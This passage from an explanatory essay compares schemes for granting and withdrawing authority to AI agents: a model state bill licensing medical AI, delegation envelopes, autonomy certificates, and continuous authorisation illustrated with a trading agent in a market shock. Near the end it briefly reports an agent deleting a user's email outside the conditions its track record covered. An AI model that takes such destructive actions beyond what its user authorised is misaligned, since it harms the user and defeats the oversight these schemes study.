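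Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people a month can't get care and 1% of them suffer serious harm as a result. A safe AI system would cut that rate to 0.5%, but an unsafe one would raise it to 3%. Granting authority a month earlier would prevent 5 serious harms if the system is safe and cause 20 extra if it isn't, so the state should do so only if it is more than 80% sure the system is safe. If physician review would hold an unsafe system's rate to 1.5%, early access would cause only 5 extra harms, and the state would need to be only 50% sure. Starting under supervision lets the state act sooner, on weaker evidence. Patients who already have a good doctor would gain much less from early access.

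The bill's argument about the harm of delay is well supported, but it does not fully justify several provisions. The bill presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific safety risk from data, and it requires a two-thirds vote of an advisory board for any general rule that materially restricts them. A company's service is therefore presumed authorised even when nobody has yet collected the data. Hospitals, by contrast, review clinicians with new privileges because that evidence is missing.

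The bill also requires a state to license a system that holds an unrestricted licence for similar work in another state. The exceptions are when the other state protects patients materially less well, the company is in trouble there, or the company wants wider authority than it had there. A company that qualifies could skip the provisional stage, which saves time but means relying on results from another population. Hospital accreditors don't allow that, and Bergman warns against it.

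A separate clause lifts the limits on location and patient numbers for people with serious needs, such as several chronic illnesses, who consent and have a physician's referral. These patients may have the most to gain, but a missed drug interaction or diagnosis is also most dangerous for them. The bill also caps damages for pain and suffering for provisional licensees in substantial compliance, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. A company would therefore bear less of the cost of its errors during the provisional period, when the least is known about them.

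### Limits that depend on the task

Proposals from computer science start with the action and what would make it safe to delegate. Besides reversibility, Tomašev and colleagues consider verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. A mathematical proof that a program can check requires almost no trust in whoever wrote it, while open-ended research requires either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Easy verification can therefore justify letting an agent attempt more, as long as the check happens before the result takes effect.

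Their framework also relies on reputation and certified capabilities, which matter most where checking is hard. Reputation is a weak basis for trusting an agent with new kinds of work, because the agent can earn it on easy tasks. The researchers also warn about chains of delegation, in which one agent passes work to a second, which passes it to a third. If each agent carries out any instruction that its safety filters don't block, a small misunderstanding at the start can pass down the whole chain unchallenged. Agents should sometimes stop and question a request that is technically allowed but ambiguous.

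Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, express the limits as a "delegation envelope", a set of actions approved in advance. Their travel agent may hold a fare by itself if the trip is domestic, the cabin is unchanged and the price rises by no more than $200. Since such conditions are often matters of judgement, they let an agent take action *a* alone only if

Pr(all the conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

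where R(a) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. They don't say what the threshold should be, but the refund rule's break-even accuracy could supply one. The difficulty is that the agent's stated confidence would have to be accurate, and where mistakes are expensive it would take a very long record to show that. Armesto and Kolb also point out that two permitted actions can be forbidden together. A clerk may draft payments and may approve payments, but should not approve a payment that the same clerk drafted. Their proposal is untested.

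### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy and propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and working environment. The developer would submit the agent with an autonomy case, a structured argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The certifier, which might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, would test this claim privately. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

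To find an agent's level, the certifier would set a success rate and run the agent on tasks with no human help. An agent that reached that rate would count as level 5. Otherwise, a person would give approvals, then answer questions, then share the work, until the agent reached the rate. Its level would depend on the least human involvement it needed to do so.

The certificate is meant to assure people that an agent will consult its user, but that procedure tests whether the agent could manage without consulting. A capable agent whose developer designed it to ask before every purchase might succeed alone in the test and be rated level 5. An agent that is truly at level 4 can also ask for approval as certified and still propose bad purchases, so the level isn't a safety rating. Feng and colleagues see the autonomy case as one part of a wider safety case.

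*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) similarly proposes moving agents through four stages of autonomy based on "demonstrated reliability". It uses an email agent as an example but doesn't specify how much reliability each stage requires, so a firm would have to set its own thresholds.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

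A licence or certificate rests on evidence from the past, and the conditions behind that evidence can disappear overnight. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that keeps checking whether the evidence still supports the authority. It distinguishes valid evidence, which is genuine and up to date, from applicable evidence, which was gathered under conditions like the present ones. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

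Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, X)

where X is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. One of Shajari's examples is a trading agent during a market shock. With invented figures, it runs like this:

1. A firm sets a ceiling of $2 million on the agent's positions. The agent currently has authority for $1 million, because it did well in tests on days when prices moved by less than 3%.
2. Prices fall 9% in a morning. The agent's model, strategy, tools and passwords are all the same as before.
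3. The test results are still valid, since nobody has found anything wrong with them. But they no longer apply, because they came from calm markets.
4. The claim that rested on them, that the agent can safely manage $1 million, loses its support.
5. The firm's policy says what the agent may do without that claim. Its limit drops to $100,000, and larger trades need a person's approval.

The firm has no evidence that the agent trades well in a crash, and that is enough reason to reduce its authority, even though nobody has shown that it trades badly in one. When the market calms down, the old results apply again and the firm can raise the limit, up to the $2 million ceiling.

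An order the agent placed just before the shock could still be waiting in a queue, so a $1 million trade could go through even after the firm lowers the limit. To prevent this, Shajari gives each state of the agent's authority a version number. If the order carries number 41 and lowering the limit has raised the number to 42, a checkpoint in front of the broker rejects the order, and the agent has to seek authorisation again.

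Shajari tested a prototype on scripted scenarios in one simulated trading system. The prototype cut and restored authority as intended, ignored changes that didn't matter, and stopped outdated orders before they reached the simulated broker. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that it would reduce losses in a real market or work in another field, and Shajari doesn't claim that they do.

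Knowing which conditions to write down is harder, because the system can't respond to a change that nobody thought to monitor. A trading firm would think of prices, which are easy to monitor. Summer Yue's evidence about OpenClaw applied only to small inboxes, but she had no reason to list inbox size as a condition until the agent began deleting her email.

### The proposals compared

| | Evidence required | Who judges it | After an update | What triggers withdrawal |
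|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital privileges (for doctors) | First local cases, then regular reviews | The hospital's medical staff | New review for each new procedure | Poor results or doubts about competence |
| Bressman's licence | Exams, supervised pilot, yearly results | Licensing board, plus each hospital | Yearly retest | Complaints or missed local thresholds |
| Bergman's licence | Exams at the human median, supervised local cases | New federal office | Renewal every one or two years | Expiry, or problems found in monitoring |
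| Model state bill | Provisional results that match a prudent human's | State licensing director | Yearly report | Worse safety results or substandard care |
| Autonomy certificate | Autonomy case and private tests | Independent certifier | New certificate, faster for minor changes | Any change that could alter behaviour |
| Continuous authorisation | Evidence that is valid and applicable now | Software that applies the organisation's policy | Recheck of the evidence affected | Loss of support for a claim |

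These schemes differ most in how they treat updates. If a developer changes its model every two months, a yearly test examines one version in six. The model bill requires companies to keep a record of each version for two years so that the state can reconstruct a decision, but it exempts parts they can't inspect, such as another company's language model. Replacing such a part would often change the system's behaviour more than replacing any other.

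Autonomy certificates deal properly with changes to a system, but they require frequent recertification. Continuous authorisation appears to require less work because it rechecks only the evidence that depends on whatever changed. This works well for a new data feed or a lower spending limit. However, a new language model could affect almost everything the agent does, so nearly all the evidence would need rechecking, and continuous authorisation would avoid little work. Fixed renewal dates are still useful with either approach because they make someone look for changes that the listed conditions don't cover.

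Bressman's division of labour between a national board and hospitals makes sense because each would judge a different kind of evidence. A national board can test once whether a model correctly identifies drug interactions, and every hospital can use the result, but only the hospital can find out how often the system fails with its own patients and records. Independent certifiers raise another problem if developers choose and pay them, because a developer can pick the least demanding one.

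An AI system's authority is easiest to withdraw when something or someone else can take over. A trading agent can drop to making recommendations within seconds, and a hospital that suspends one surgeon usually has another. Bergman's rural clinic might have nobody. The model bill requires every company to plan for losing its licence and to hand over patients' data within 72 hours, but handing over data doesn't provide anyone to treat the patients. A regulator who knows that suspending a system will leave a town without care may hesitate even when the evidence is clear, so a replacement should be arranged before the system is licensed.
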